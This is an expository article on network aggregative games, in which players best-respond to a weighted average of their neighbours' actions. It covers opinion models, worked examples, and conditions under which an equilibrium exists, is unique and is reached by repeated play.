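# Best-response play in network games where players react to a weighted average of their neighbours

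## The game: players, weights and best responses

A network aggregative game is a mathematical model of a group whose members, called players, react to a weighted average of their neighbours' actions. Each player chooses an action and has a cost that depends on that action and on the average. A player's neighbours are the players it has links to, so different players react to different averages. Researchers have used these models to study how opinions spread among friends, how peers influence effort at school or in crime, and how buildings plan their electricity use when total demand affects the price.

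Best-response play is the simplest account of how such a group behaves over time. In each round, each player looks at the current average among its neighbours and switches to the action that is best against that average. Players don't remember earlier rounds or forecast later ones, so some authors call the process myopic. Play may settle at a point where nobody has a reason to switch, or it may cycle forever, depending on the links, the weights and how sharply the players react.

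### Where the model came from

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced aggregative games in 1970, in a German monograph on how firms with several products set prices. In an aggregative game, all players react to one common quantity. The textbook example is a market of competing producers, where each firm's profit depends on its own output and, through the market price, on the total output of all firms.

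Networks entered this literature through the economics of peer effects, where standard models assumed that a group influences all its members equally, through the group's average. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, replaced that single influence with separate influences between pairs of people. They proved that, if these influences are not too strong, each player's equilibrium effort is proportional to its Bonacich centrality, which counts the network paths starting at that player and gives longer paths less weight. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied goods that people share along social or geographic links. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride.

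The name "network aggregative game" comes from Parise, Grammatico and colleagues (2015), in *Network Aggregative Games and Distributed Mean Field Control via Consensus Theory*. They kept Selten's idea that a player responds to an aggregate rather than to each rival separately, but in their games the network determines which aggregate each player faces. The abstract of a 2015 conference paper, *Network aggregative games*, still uses the older term "quasi-aggregative games" for games in which every player may have its own aggregate. The journal version is Parise, Grammatico and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed convergence to Nash equilibria in network and average aggregative games*.

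### Actions, weights and cost

The game has N players. Each player i chooses an action x_i from a constraint set X_i, the set of actions open to that player. An action can be one number, such as an opinion between 0 and 1, or a list of n numbers, such as a building's electricity use in each of the 24 hours of a day. The constraint sets may differ between players, but Parise and colleagues assume that each one is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and compact, meaning closed and bounded.

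The network enters through the weight matrix P. Its entry P_ij, a number between 0 and 1, says how much player i weighs player j's action, and a zero means no link. Attention need not be mutual, so P_ij and P_ji can differ. Each row of P sums to 1, which makes the matrix row-stochastic. Player i's neighbour aggregate is then the weighted average

σ_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j.

The weights each player assigns sum to 1, so each row of the matrix P sums to 1. If the weights each player receives also sum to 1, then so do the columns, and P is doubly stochastic, which several convergence results require. Each player's weight on itself, P_ii, is zero here, and a later section covers the complications that arise when it is not.

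Parise and colleagues work with the quadratic cost

J_i(x_i, σ_i) = q_i x_i′Q x_i + 2(Cσ_i + c_i)′x_i,

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that x′y is the sum of the products of matching entries. Q is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, which guarantees that the first term is positive for every action except zero and grows with the square of the action's size. The matrix C says how the neighbours' average feeds into the player's cost. All players share Q and C. They differ in the positive number q_i, in the vector c_i, in their constraint sets and in their rows of P.

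When actions are single numbers and Q = 1, the cost is a parabola in the player's own action. Changing σ_i moves the bottom of the parabola left or right without changing its width, which is why these games are tractable.

### The best response

A player's best response is the action that minimises its cost given what the others do. To find it, hold σ_i fixed and ignore the constraint set for a moment. The slope of the cost with respect to x_i is 2q_i Q x_i + 2(Cσ_i + c_i), and it vanishes at

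b_i = −(q_i Q)⁻¹(Cσ_i + c_i).

Completing the square shows that the cost equals (x_i − b_i)′ q_i Q (x_i − b_i) plus a term that does not involve x_i. This expression is the squared distance between x_i and b_i as measured by q_i Q. When b_i lies outside the constraint set X_i, player i therefore minimises the cost by choosing the point of X_i nearest to b_i under this distance. This point is called the projection of b_i onto X_i, and it is unique because X_i is convex.

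When an action is a single number confined to an interval, projection replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. If b_i = 1.3 and actions must lie between 0 and 1, the best response is 1. When a constraint links several numbers, projection can change all of them. Parise and colleagues simulate people with opinions on two topics that may differ by at most 0.3. Suppose such a person would ideally move to (0.9, 0.3), and Q is the identity matrix, so distance is Euclidean. The gap of 0.6 is too large, so the person moves to the nearest permitted pair, (0.75, 0.45), and a neighbour's influence on the first topic also changes the person's opinion on the second.

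With this formula, a player can compute its best response from σ_i and its own data alone. It does not need to know its neighbours' individual actions or anything about players further away.

### Equilibrium, complements and substitutes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which every player is best responding, so no player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. In the quadratic game, each x_i is then the projection of −(q_i Q)⁻¹(Cσ_i + c_i) onto X_i, where σ_i is computed from the equilibrium actions. If the actions stop changing under best-response play, they form a Nash equilibrium. Some later results give only an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

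When actions are single numbers, the sign of C determines how a player reacts to its neighbours. With Q = 1, raising σ_i by one unit changes the unconstrained response by −C/q_i. If C is negative, players do more when their neighbours do more, and economists call the actions strategic complements. If C is positive, players do less when their neighbours do more, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Opinions are complements, while contributions to a shared good are typically substitutes, because a neighbour's contribution reduces the need for one's own.

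*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses a standard example in which player i chooses an effort of zero or more and has the best response max{0, a_i − K_i z_i}, where z_i aggregates the neighbours' efforts. If two linked players both have a = 1 and do not influence each other, each exerts an effort of 1. When K = 1/2, their efforts are substitutes and each settles at 2/3. When K = −1/2, their efforts are complements and each settles at 2. Stronger substitution, such as K = 2, produces three equilibria. In one, both players exert an effort of 1/3, and in the other two, one player exerts an effort of 1 while the other free rides and exerts none.

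Many games are neither purely of complements nor purely of substitutes. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model of a race, a player works harder as its rivals' average effort rises to half the maximum, then becomes discouraged and works less as their effort rises further. A game can also combine both effects when actions have several components. If people divide their time between crime and education, a friend's crime may raise a person's own crime and lower their schooling. Results that cover only complements or only substitutes don't apply to these games.

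### Sums and averages

Much of the economics literature has players react to a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions rather than an average. Parise and Ozdaglar, for example, allow any non-negative weights, so the rows of the weight matrix need not sum to 1. On a network where every player has d neighbours and every link has weight 1, the sum is d times the average. A game with coefficient K on the sum is then the same as one with coefficient dK on the average, so results carry over once the coefficient is rescaled.

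When some players have more neighbours than others, no single rescaling turns the sum of neighbours' actions into their average. In *Peer Effects in Education, Sport, and Screen Activities*, Liu, Patacchini and Zenou tie the two versions to different motives. In the "local-aggregate" model, the total effort of a person's friends affects how much the person benefits from an activity, whereas in the "local-average" model, a person loses utility by departing from what friends do on average. The equilibrium formulas differ only in the matrix, and dividing each row of the local-aggregate matrix by its total gives the local-average one. Behaviour can still differ between the models, because a new friend who makes a small effort always raises the sum but lowers the average if the existing friends do more on average.

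### Opinion models as best responses

The best-known special case, which predates the theory, is the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person holds a numerical opinion and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. Under broad conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) studied a version in which each person also has a fixed private view s_i that keeps influencing the opinion they express, so disagreement can last.

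Both rules are best responses in a quadratic game. Let person i pay

Σ_j P_ij (x_i − x_j)² + θ_i (x_i − s_i)².

The first part is the discomfort of differing from one's neighbours and the second the discomfort of betraying one's own view, with θ_i ≥ 0 measuring stubbornness. Multiply out the squares, use the fact that the weights sum to 1, and drop whatever does not involve x_i. What remains is (1 + θ_i)x_i² − 2(σ_i + θ_i s_i)x_i. This is the general cost with q_i = 1 + θ_i, Q = 1, C = −1 and c_i = −θ_i s_i, so the best response is

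x_i = (σ_i + θ_i s_i)/(1 + θ_i).

That is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. At θ_i = 1 a person gives equal weight to the neighbours and to the private view, and at θ_i = 3 the private view gets three quarters of the weight. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), the same rule is (1 − γ_i)σ_i + γ_i s_i, with γ_i = θ_i/(1 + θ_i). Setting θ_i = 0 for everyone gives DeGroot averaging, and then any state of full agreement is a Nash equilibrium. The model also covers someone who never moves, by giving them a constraint set that contains only s_i.

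Stubbornness parameters from different papers may not be directly comparable. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, sum the disagreement with all neighbours instead of averaging it, and put a weight K_i on the private view. Their best response for a person with d_i neighbours is (Σ_j x_j + K_i s_i)/(d_i + K_i), where the sum runs over the neighbours. Dividing top and bottom by d_i gives the rule above with θ_i = K_i/d_i, so the same K_i makes a person with many neighbours less stubborn than a person with few.

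People don't need to calculate costs to play this game, since averaging and minimising produce the same numbers. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) uses the game to measure the cost of disagreement. It compares the sum of everyone's costs in equilibrium with the lowest sum that any set of opinions could achieve. In one example, three people form a path and have private views 0, 1/2 and 1. The outer two settle at 1/4 and 3/4, although 1/3 and 2/3 would be better for the group, because neither considers that moving inwards would lower the middle person's cost. The total cost is 3/8 in equilibrium and 1/3 at the minimum, a ratio of 9/8, and the paper proves that no network with symmetric weights has a higher ratio.

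That bound no longer holds when attention can be one-way. Suppose n − 1 people with private view 0 all listen to one leader with view 1, who listens to nobody. The followers settle at 1/2, and the total cost is (n − 1)/2. The leader could reduce it to at most 1 by moving to 0, but has no reason to. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) extends the comparison to opinions on several topics at once, and still treats repeated averaging as a sequence of best responses.

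### Three people in a line

A small case is useful to have at hand. Three people stand in a line. The two at the ends listen only to the person in the middle, who weighs both ends equally, so the rows of P are (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0). All three have stubbornness θ = 1, and their private views are s = (0, 0, 1). Each best response is the midpoint between a person's neighbour aggregate and private view:

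x_1 = x_2/2,  x_2 = (x_1 + x_3)/4,  x_3 = (x_2 + 1)/2.

Adding the first and last equations gives x_1 + x_3 = x_2 + 1/2. Substituting this into the middle equation gives x_2 = 1/6, so the equilibrium is (1/12, 1/6, 7/12). The dissenter on the right has moved from 1 to 7/12, much further than the other two players. All three still disagree, but none would gain by changing position alone.

Now let everyone start from their private view and respond at the same moment, round after round.

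| Round | Left | Middle | Right | Largest distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/48 |
| Equilibrium | 1/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 0 |

From the first round on, the distance halves each time. After round one the middle person is too high and both ends are too low. After round two the reverse is true, because each side responds to the other's previous position.

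On the same line, summing over neighbours instead of averaging changes the equilibrium. With Ghaderi and Srikant's cost and K = 1 for everyone, the middle person has an effective stubbornness of only 1/2 because they have two neighbours. The equilibrium becomes (1/8, 1/4, 5/8), so all three people end up closer to the dissenter's initial opinion.

### How strong is the network's influence?

The halving in the table does not depend on the starting point. If no person's opinion differs by more than δ between two states of the line, the neighbour aggregates also differ by at most δ, because they are averages. Each best response gives the aggregate a weight of one half, so after one round the two states are within δ/2 of each other. An update that shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor is a contraction. A contraction cannot have two equilibria, because the update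 would have to leave both unchanged and also shrink the distance between them. Repeated updates converge to its single equilibrium.

Whether an update is a contraction can depend on how distance is measured, so the theory uses three numbers that summarise the network. The maximum row sum is the largest total weight that any player puts on others. It applies when distance is the largest difference in any one player's action, as in the argument just given, and it is always 1 for weighted averages. The spectral norm is the most by which the matrix can stretch a list of actions, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. For the line it is √2, because when the middle player moves by one unit, the aggregates of both ends move by one unit, which is a change of length √2.

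Stubbornness divides both numbers by 1 + θ. For the line with θ = 1, they become 0.5 and 0.71. Both are below 1, so either is enough to prove that the update is a contraction. With θ = 0.2, the row sum is 0.83 but the other number is 1.18, so only the row sum proves it.

The smallest eigenvalue matters mainly for substitutes on symmetric networks. An eigenvector is a pattern of actions that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A negative eigenvalue reverses the pattern's sign. Consider a network where everyone has a link of weight 1 to everyone else. If all N players raise their actions by one unit, the sum of each player's neighbours' actions rises by N − 1. If the players' changes instead add up to zero, each player's sum changes by minus its own change. The spectral norm is therefore N − 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is only −1. Parise and Ozdaglar compute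 the three measures for several networks of four players with links of weight 1, and the table compares some of these networks with the line.

| Network | Spectral norm | Maximum row sum | Size of smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two pairs, with all links running between the pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three players listen to a fourth, who listens to nobody | 1.73 | 1 | not used (asymmetric) |
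| The three-person line, averaged weights | 1.41 | 1 | not used (asymmetric) |

Parise and Ozdaglar's conditions for a single equilibrium all compare one of these measures with the curvature of a player's own cost. The differences within a row show how much a condition's strictness can depend on which measure the theorem uses.

Without stubbornness, the update on the line is no longer a contraction. It is only nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the largest difference between two states but need not reduce it. Starting again from (0, 0, 1) with θ = 0, the three people move to (0, 1/2, 0) and then alternate forever between (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 0). Ghaderi and Srikant describe the same alternation on a ring with an even number of people. Agreement at any common value would be an equilibrium, but simultaneous best responses from this start never reach one.

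## When an equilibrium exists and is the only one

The game with three people in a line has exactly one equilibrium if each person is at least somewhat stubborn. If none of them is stubborn, every state in which all three agree is an equilibrium. Other games have two or three equilibria, and a few have none. Weak conditions guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but whether it is the only one depends on how strongly a player's costs respond to its neighbours' actions compared with its own action.

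### Existence

Let X be the set of all permitted combinations of actions, and let B map each combination x to the players' best responses to it. An equilibrium is a combination that B leaves unchanged. In the quadratic game, B averages the actions of each player's neighbours, applies a linear formula to each average and projects each result onto that player's constraint set X_i. These steps are all continuous, so B is continuous. Every X_i is convex and compact, so X is too, and B always returns a point of X.

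The proof is completed by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal. Parise and colleagues apply the theorem to the averages rather than the actions, looking for a list of neighbour averages that the players' responses to it reproduce. Their last step uses the assumption that each player puts zero weight on its own action, since otherwise a player could shift its own average by deviating.

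Without an upper limit on actions, the proof can fail. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, give an example with two players whose efforts are strong complements. Efforts can be any nonnegative number, and each player's best response is 1 plus twice the other's effort. An equilibrium would require x_1 = 1 + 2x_2 and x_2 = 1 + 2x_1, but the only solution is x_1 = x_2 = −1, so no equilibrium exists. If efforts were capped at 10, both players exerting 10 would be an equilibrium. No cap is needed when efforts are substitutes, because a player never does more than it would alone, which keeps its best responses within a bounded interval.

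### Equilibrium as an inequality

Brouwer's theorem can show that an equilibrium exists, but not how many there are. To study the number of equilibria, Parise and Ozdaglar rewrite the definition of equilibrium as a variational inequality, a condition on slopes that must hold in every permitted direction.

Let F_i(x) be player i's marginal cost, the slope of its cost with respect to its own action. In the quadratic game, this is the slope 2q_i Q x_i + 2(Cσ_i + c_i) that gave the best response. Stack the marginal costs of all players into one long list F(x). Then x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

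F(x*)′(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Each player's cost is convex in its own action, so x_i* is player i's best response exactly when no permitted move away from x_i* initially lowers that player's cost, which means F_i(x*)′(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0 for every x_i in X_i. Adding these inequalities over the players gives the inequality above. Conversely, if the inequality above holds, applying it to an x that differs from x* only in player i's action makes every other player's term zero and leaves player i's inequality.

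When actions are single numbers, the condition means that a player strictly between its limits has a marginal cost of zero. A player at its lower limit has a marginal cost of zero or more, so doing more would not help. In the earlier example of two players with best responses max{0, 1 − 2x_j}, one exerts an effort of 1 and the other free rides. Their marginal costs are F_1 = x_1 + 2x_2 − 1 and F_2 = x_2 + 2x_1 − 1. At (1, 0) these equal 0 and 1, so the contributor has no reason to change its effort and the free rider would lose by starting to contribute.

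Now suppose that x and y are both equilibria. Put y into the inequality for x, put x into the inequality for y, and add the two. The result is

(F(x) − F(y))′(x − y) ≤ 0.

An operator F is strongly monotone if, for some α > 0, (F(x) − F(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ α‖x − y‖² for all action profiles x and y. If F has this property, the game has at most one equilibrium. Strong monotonicity also guarantees that an equilibrium exists when the action sets are closed and convex but unbounded.

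A weaker property is enough for uniqueness, because the same argument works for each player separately. If x and y are both equilibria, every player's term (F_i(x) − F_i(y))′(x_i − y_i) is zero or negative. So it is enough that, for any two different combinations of actions, at least one player's term is positive. Such an F is called a P-function. Parise and Ozdaglar use a "uniform" version, in which that player's term is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between the two combinations. This again guarantees existence without bounded action sets. When actions have several components, they distinguish this condition on players' terms from a weaker one on the terms of single components. The weaker condition gives uniqueness only when each component has its own interval, which rules out a budget shared across components. Strong monotonicity and the P-function property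 also lead to different results about repeated play.

### Own costs against network influence

Whether F has these properties depends on two rates. The first, κ1, is the smallest rate at which a player's own action raises its marginal cost, over all players, actions and directions. The second, κ2, is the largest rate at which the neighbour aggregate changes marginal cost. For the quadratic cost, κ1 is twice the smallest q_i times the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and κ2 is twice the spectral norm of C. Doubling every player's cost function doubles both rates, so their ratio stays the same.

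Parise and Ozdaglar prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if κ1 exceeds κ2 times a measure of the network. They give three such conditions, which also apply when players react to a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions.

| κ1 must exceed κ2 times | Games it covers | Property of F |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | All | Strongly monotone, and a P-function |
| Maximum row sum | All | P-function |
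| Size of smallest eigenvalue | Symmetric network, substitutes, same reaction for everyone | Strongly monotone |
| Size of smallest eigenvalue | Symmetric network, substitutes of unequal strength, single-number actions | P-function |

The argument for the spectral norm bounds (F(x) − F(y))′d from below, where d = x − y is the difference between two combinations of actions. The players' own actions contribute at least κ1‖d‖² to this product. The aggregates change by at most the spectral norm times ‖d‖, so the network can reduce the product by at most κ2 times the spectral norm times ‖d‖². If κ1 is larger than κ2 times the spectral norm, the product is therefore at least a positive multiple of ‖d‖².

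The row-sum argument uses only the player whose action differs most between x and y, by an amount m. The change in that player's own action contributes at least κ1m² to its term. No neighbour's action differs by more than m, so the player's aggregate differs by at most the row sum times m, which reduces the term by at most κ2 times the row sum times m². This player's term is therefore positive, and a P-function requires only one positive term. The other players' terms may be negative, and so may the total.

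Parise and Ozdaglar show that F can fail to be monotone even when the equilibrium is unique. In their example, five followers react to a leader with strength 0.9, efforts are substitutes, and κ1 = 1. The row sum is 1, so the row-sum condition holds. If the leader's effort rises by √5 and each follower's falls by 1, the players' own actions contribute 5 + 5 = 10 to the total, but the network effects subtract 0.9 × 5√5, or about 10.06. The total is negative, so F is not monotone, although the leader's own term is positive.

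When actions have several components, κ1 depends on how a player's own activities affect one another. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model of crime and education, a coefficient β measures how much one activity makes the other more costly to the same person, and κ1 = 1 − |β|. If β = 0.5, the guarantee stops holding at half the network influence that it would for two unrelated activities. Limiting each person's total time does not change the spectral-norm and row-sum conditions.

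### Which condition is easiest to meet?

If κ1 = 1 and δ is the absolute value of κ2, each condition becomes an upper limit on δ, equal to 1 divided by the network measure it uses. For four players all linked to each other with weight 1, the spectral norm and the row sum both give a limit of 1/3, and the smallest eigenvalue gives a limit of 1 for substitutes. With N players linked in the same way, the first limit becomes 1/(N − 1), while the limit for substitutes stays at 1.

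When three players react only to a fourth, who reacts to nobody, the spectral norm gives a limit of about 0.58 and the largest row sum gives a limit of 1. The gap also widens here as the number of players N grows, because the spectral norm of this star network is √(N − 1) while its largest row sum stays at 1.

Most networks with unequal influence are less extreme than that. Parise and Ozdaglar describe one with a trend-setter, whose decisions affect the others much more than anyone else's. The network's spectral norm is 1.7437 and its row sum is 1.2. For a game of complements on this network, the spectral norm condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ up to 0.5735, and the row sum condition does so for δ up to 0.8333.

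On a symmetric network, the spectral norm is never larger than the maximum row sum, so the row-sum condition covers no case that the spectral-norm condition misses. For weighted averages, the spectral norm is never smaller than the maximum row sum. Every row sums to 1, and the spectral norm is at least 1 because raising every action by one unit raises every average by one unit. The row-sum condition is therefore κ1 > κ2 on any network. If P is doubly stochastic, the spectral norm equals 1 and the two conditions agree.

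In the three-person line, a person's marginal cost is 2(1 + θ)x_i − 2(σ_i + θs_i), so κ1 = 2(1 + θ) and κ2 = 2. The spectral-norm condition requires stubbornness θ above 0.41, whereas any positive θ satisfies the row-sum condition. At θ = 0.2, κ1 is 2.4, which exceeds the row-sum threshold of 2 but not the spectral-norm threshold of 2√2, so only the row sum guarantees uniqueness. Likewise, only the row sum proved that the update is a contraction.

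Even so, F is strongly monotone on the line at θ = 0.2. The inner product (F(x) − F(y))′(x − y) depends on P only through the average of P_ij and P_ji for each pair of players. The matrix of these averages has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.06, well below the spectral norm of P, so F is strongly monotone for any θ above 0.06. The spectral norm is a convenient upper bound on that eigenvalue, but it can be loose on one-sided networks.

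Each of the three conditions is sufficient for a unique equilibrium, but a game that meets none of them may still have only one. Suppose three players react only to a fourth, whose choice does not depend on theirs. Each of the three has one best response to that choice, so the equilibrium is unique however strongly they react.

In the model of a race, players work harder as their rivals' average effort rises, then become discouraged as it rises further. Here too, the equilibrium is unique for a wider range of γ, the strength of the network effect, than the conditions guarantee. With efforts between 1 and 5, the row-sum condition guarantees uniqueness for γ below 0.2, but Parise and Ozdaglar calculate that with two players the equilibrium is unique up to γ = 0.4866. Beyond that point, two more equilibria appear, in which one player works hard and the other does little. From γ = 1 on, the efforts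 in these two equilibria are at the limits of 5 and 1.

That result requires that a rival's effort can discourage a player. Parise and Ozdaglar cite a theorem by Belhaj and co-authors for races in which a rival's effort always encourages a player to try harder. If this encouragement weakens as the rival's effort grows, the equilibrium is unique however strong the network effect is.

### Complements, substitutes and the smallest eigenvalue

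The two best-known uniqueness results in economics are special cases of these conditions. Both concern games in which each player's effort is a single non-negative number, all players react with the same strength δ to a weighted sum of their neighbours' efforts, and the network is symmetric.

For complements, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou's condition is that δ times the spectral norm is below 1. On a symmetric network, the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue. If a is the list of efforts that players would choose alone, all of them positive, the equilibrium is

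x = a + δPa + δ²P²a + δ³P³a + …

The second term is the direct influence of neighbours, the third is the influence of neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The full series is the sum over network paths that defines Bonacich centrality, and it is finite for every such a exactly when the uniqueness condition holds. Above the threshold, each round of mutual encouragement is stronger than the one before.

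For substitutes, the signs alternate:

x = a − δPa + δ²P²a − δ³P³a + …

This series describes the equilibrium if it converges and every player is active. A neighbour's effort lowers mine, but the effort of my neighbour's neighbour raises it, because my neighbour then does less. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, found that the equilibria of these games depend on the network's lowest eigenvalue. The equilibrium is unique if δ times the absolute value of that eigenvalue is below 1, even if the series does not converge.

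The smallest eigenvalue matters because the total (F(x) − F(y))′d now equals ‖d‖² + δd′Pd, and on a symmetric network d′Pd is never less than the smallest eigenvalue times ‖d‖². For a given ‖d‖, d′Pd is lowest when neighbours move in opposite directions, and how low it gets depends on whether all neighbours can do so at once. They can if the players form two groups with links only between the groups, since one group can go up while the other goes down. In a connected network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the smallest eigenvalue is as large in absolute value as the spectral norm only if the network has this two-group form. A network with triangles cannot have this form, because three players who all affect each other cannot each move in the opposite direction to the other two.

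Adding links can remove equilibria. Suppose four players have the best response max{0, 1 − δz_i}, where z_i is the sum of their neighbours' efforts. They form two pairs, and each player is linked to both members of the other pair but not to their own partner. The smallest eigenvalue is −2, so a unique equilibrium is guaranteed only for δ below 1/2. At δ = 0.6, all four can exert 5/11, but there are also two equilibria in which both members of one pair exert 1 and the other pair exerts nothing. If partners are also linked, the smallest eigenvalue becomes −1 and the limit on δ rises to 1. The only equilibrium at δ = 0.6 is then for all four to exert 5/14. The members of a pair can no longer both exert 1, because each one's effort now reduces the other's.

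The effect is even larger when players react to averages on the complete network. The smallest eigenvalue of P is then −1/(N − 1), so with 101 players and substitutes, the equilibrium is unique for any δ below 100, while the row-sum condition guarantees uniqueness only for δ below 1.

With complements, the sign in front of d′Pd is negative, and the worst case is a change in which everyone moves in the same direction. Uniqueness then depends on the largest eigenvalue, and a condition on the smallest does not guarantee it. Parise and Ozdaglar give the counterexample of a complete network of three or more players, each of whom wants to match the average effort of the others. The smallest-eigenvalue condition holds in this game, which is DeGroot's opinion model again, but any profile in which all players exert the same effort is an equilibrium.

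Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, extended the smallest-eigenvalue condition to payoffs that need not be quadratic. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that Melo's analysis relies on strong monotonicity, which can fail when players react with different strengths, even for substitutes on a symmetric network. In their example, ten players are all linked to each other, and nine react with strength 0.1 and one with strength 0.9. The smallest-eigenvalue condition holds, since 0.9 × 1 is below 1, but F is not monotone.

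The equilibrium is still unique because F is still a P-function. If we divide each player's term by that player's own reaction strength, the network part of the total becomes d′Pd, as if everyone reacted equally, and the total is positive. Reaction strengths are positive, so dividing by them doesn't change the sign of any term, and at least one of the original terms must be positive. This argument applies only when each player's action is a single number. Parise and Ozdaglar leave open whether the smallest-eigenvalue condition is enough when actions have several components and reactions differ between players.

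### What happens at and above the threshold

The simplest game with many equilibria has two players, each with the best response max{0, 1 − δx_j}. The smallest eigenvalue for this game is −1, so the threshold is δ = 1. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies the same model on larger networks.

At δ = 1, each player wants the two efforts to add up to 1, so every split (1 − z, z) with z between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. If one player does a little less and the other makes up the difference, both marginal costs stay at zero. When δ < 1, such a shift makes both players want to move back, and the only equilibrium has each player exert effort 1/(1 + δ). When δ > 1, there are three equilibria, as in the earlier game with K = 2.

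Misiak and Dziubiński restate the general result of Bramoullé and colleagues for networks of any size. When δ is above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which at least one player does nothing. Such free riding can also occur below the threshold if players differ in how much they would do alone, but there is then only one equilibrium.

### An exact test for linear best responses

Naghizadeh and Liu found that when best responses have the form max{0, a_i − K_i z_i}, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every choice of the numbers a_i if and only if a matrix M is a P-matrix. M has ones on the diagonal and K_i P_ij everywhere else. It is a P-matrix if its determinant is positive and so is the determinant of every smaller matrix made by keeping only the rows and columns that belong to some group of players. The smaller matrices matter because players who do nothing drop out of the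 equations and leave a smaller game among the active players.

For two players with a link of weight 1 in each direction, the test reduces to K_1K_2 < 1. If K_1 = 4 and K_2 = 1/5, the product is 0.8, so the equilibrium is unique even though the row-sum and spectral-norm conditions both fail. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, the product is negative, so the equilibrium is unique however strongly they react.

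The test concerns uniqueness for every choice of a_1 and a_2, so a game that fails it can still have a single equilibrium for some choices. With K_1 = K_2 = 2 the test fails, and a_1 = a_2 = 1 gives three equilibria. But if a_1 stays at 1 and a_2 is only 0.1, then in the only equilibrium player 1 exerts 1 and player 2 exerts nothing. Player 2 would never do enough alone to make player 1 stop.

Earlier results follow from the exact test and become sharper:

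- On a symmetric network where everyone reacts with the same strength, M is a P-matrix exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive. For substitutes, this is the smallest-eigenvalue condition of Bramoullé and colleagues, which Naghizadeh and Liu thereby show to be necessary too.
- For complements on any network, M is a P-matrix exactly when the eigenvalues of the matrix of reactions K_i P_ij are all below 1 in size. If this fails, some choice of the a_i leaves the game without any equilibrium. With complements and no upper limit on effort, guaranteed existence and guaranteed uniqueness are therefore the same condition.

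The exact condition can take a lot of computation to check. A game with 30 players has more than a billion groups to go through, and deciding whether an equilibrium is unique is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known that works in all cases. The spectral norm, the row sum and the smallest eigenvalue, by contrast, are all quick to compute.

### Several networks at once, and very large ones

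*United We Fall* (Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh, 2024) extends these conditions to players who interact on more than one network. It considers firms whose cybersecurity investments affect each other through, for example, both a communications network and an energy network. The combined game uses a weighted average of the two networks' matrices.

Combining two networks that each guarantee a unique equilibrium can produce a network that doesn't. In Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh's example, firm 1 reacts to firm 2 with strength 4 on the first network, and firm 2 reacts to firm 1 with strength 1/5. On the second network, only firm 2 reacts, with strength 1. The products of the two reactions are 0.8 and 0, both below 1, so each network passes the exact test. Averaging the networks with equal weight gives strengths of 2 and 0.6, with a product of 1.2. If firms 1 and 2 would invest 1 and 0.5 on their own, the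 combined game has two equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The combined network fails the test because it takes a strong reaction by firm 1 from the first network and a fairly strong reaction by firm 2 from the second.

Either of two conditions rules this out. The first is that both networks are symmetric and each guarantees a unique equilibrium, in which case any weighted average of them does too. The second is that both networks meet the row-sum condition, which requires the total size of the influences on each firm to be below 1. Any weighted average then meets it as well, so the equilibrium is unique even without symmetry.

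If only the first of two symmetric networks guarantees uniqueness, the largest eigenvalue matters for substitutes too. With equal weights, the combined game does not guarantee uniqueness if the absolute value of the second network's smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 plus the first network's largest eigenvalue. A well-connected first network raises this limit because its links can dampen the opposing movements that the second network permits, as the links inside the pairs did in the four-player example.

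*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) carries a uniqueness condition over to stochastic games on networks and on graphons, which describe the limit of ever larger networks by giving a link strength for every pair in a continuum of players. For a symmetric network of N players with link weights between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is unique if

ℓ × (largest eigenvalue) < α × N.

Here α measures the curvature of a player's payoff in its own action, and ℓ measures the effect of the aggregate on marginal payoff, so they correspond to κ1 and κ2. The largest eigenvalue of such a network is at most N. The equilibrium is therefore unique on every such network of any size, and on every graphon, if ℓ < α. This condition is the counterpart of the spectral-norm condition. It does not depend on the sign of the influence, so it can be much stricter than necessary for substitutes.

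## How the equilibrium moves when links or weights change

When a game has a single equilibrium, changing a link or a weight shifts it to a single new one, and even players far from the change usually act differently. This section compares fixed networks, and a later section covers links that change while players are still adjusting.

### The equilibrium as a sum over walks

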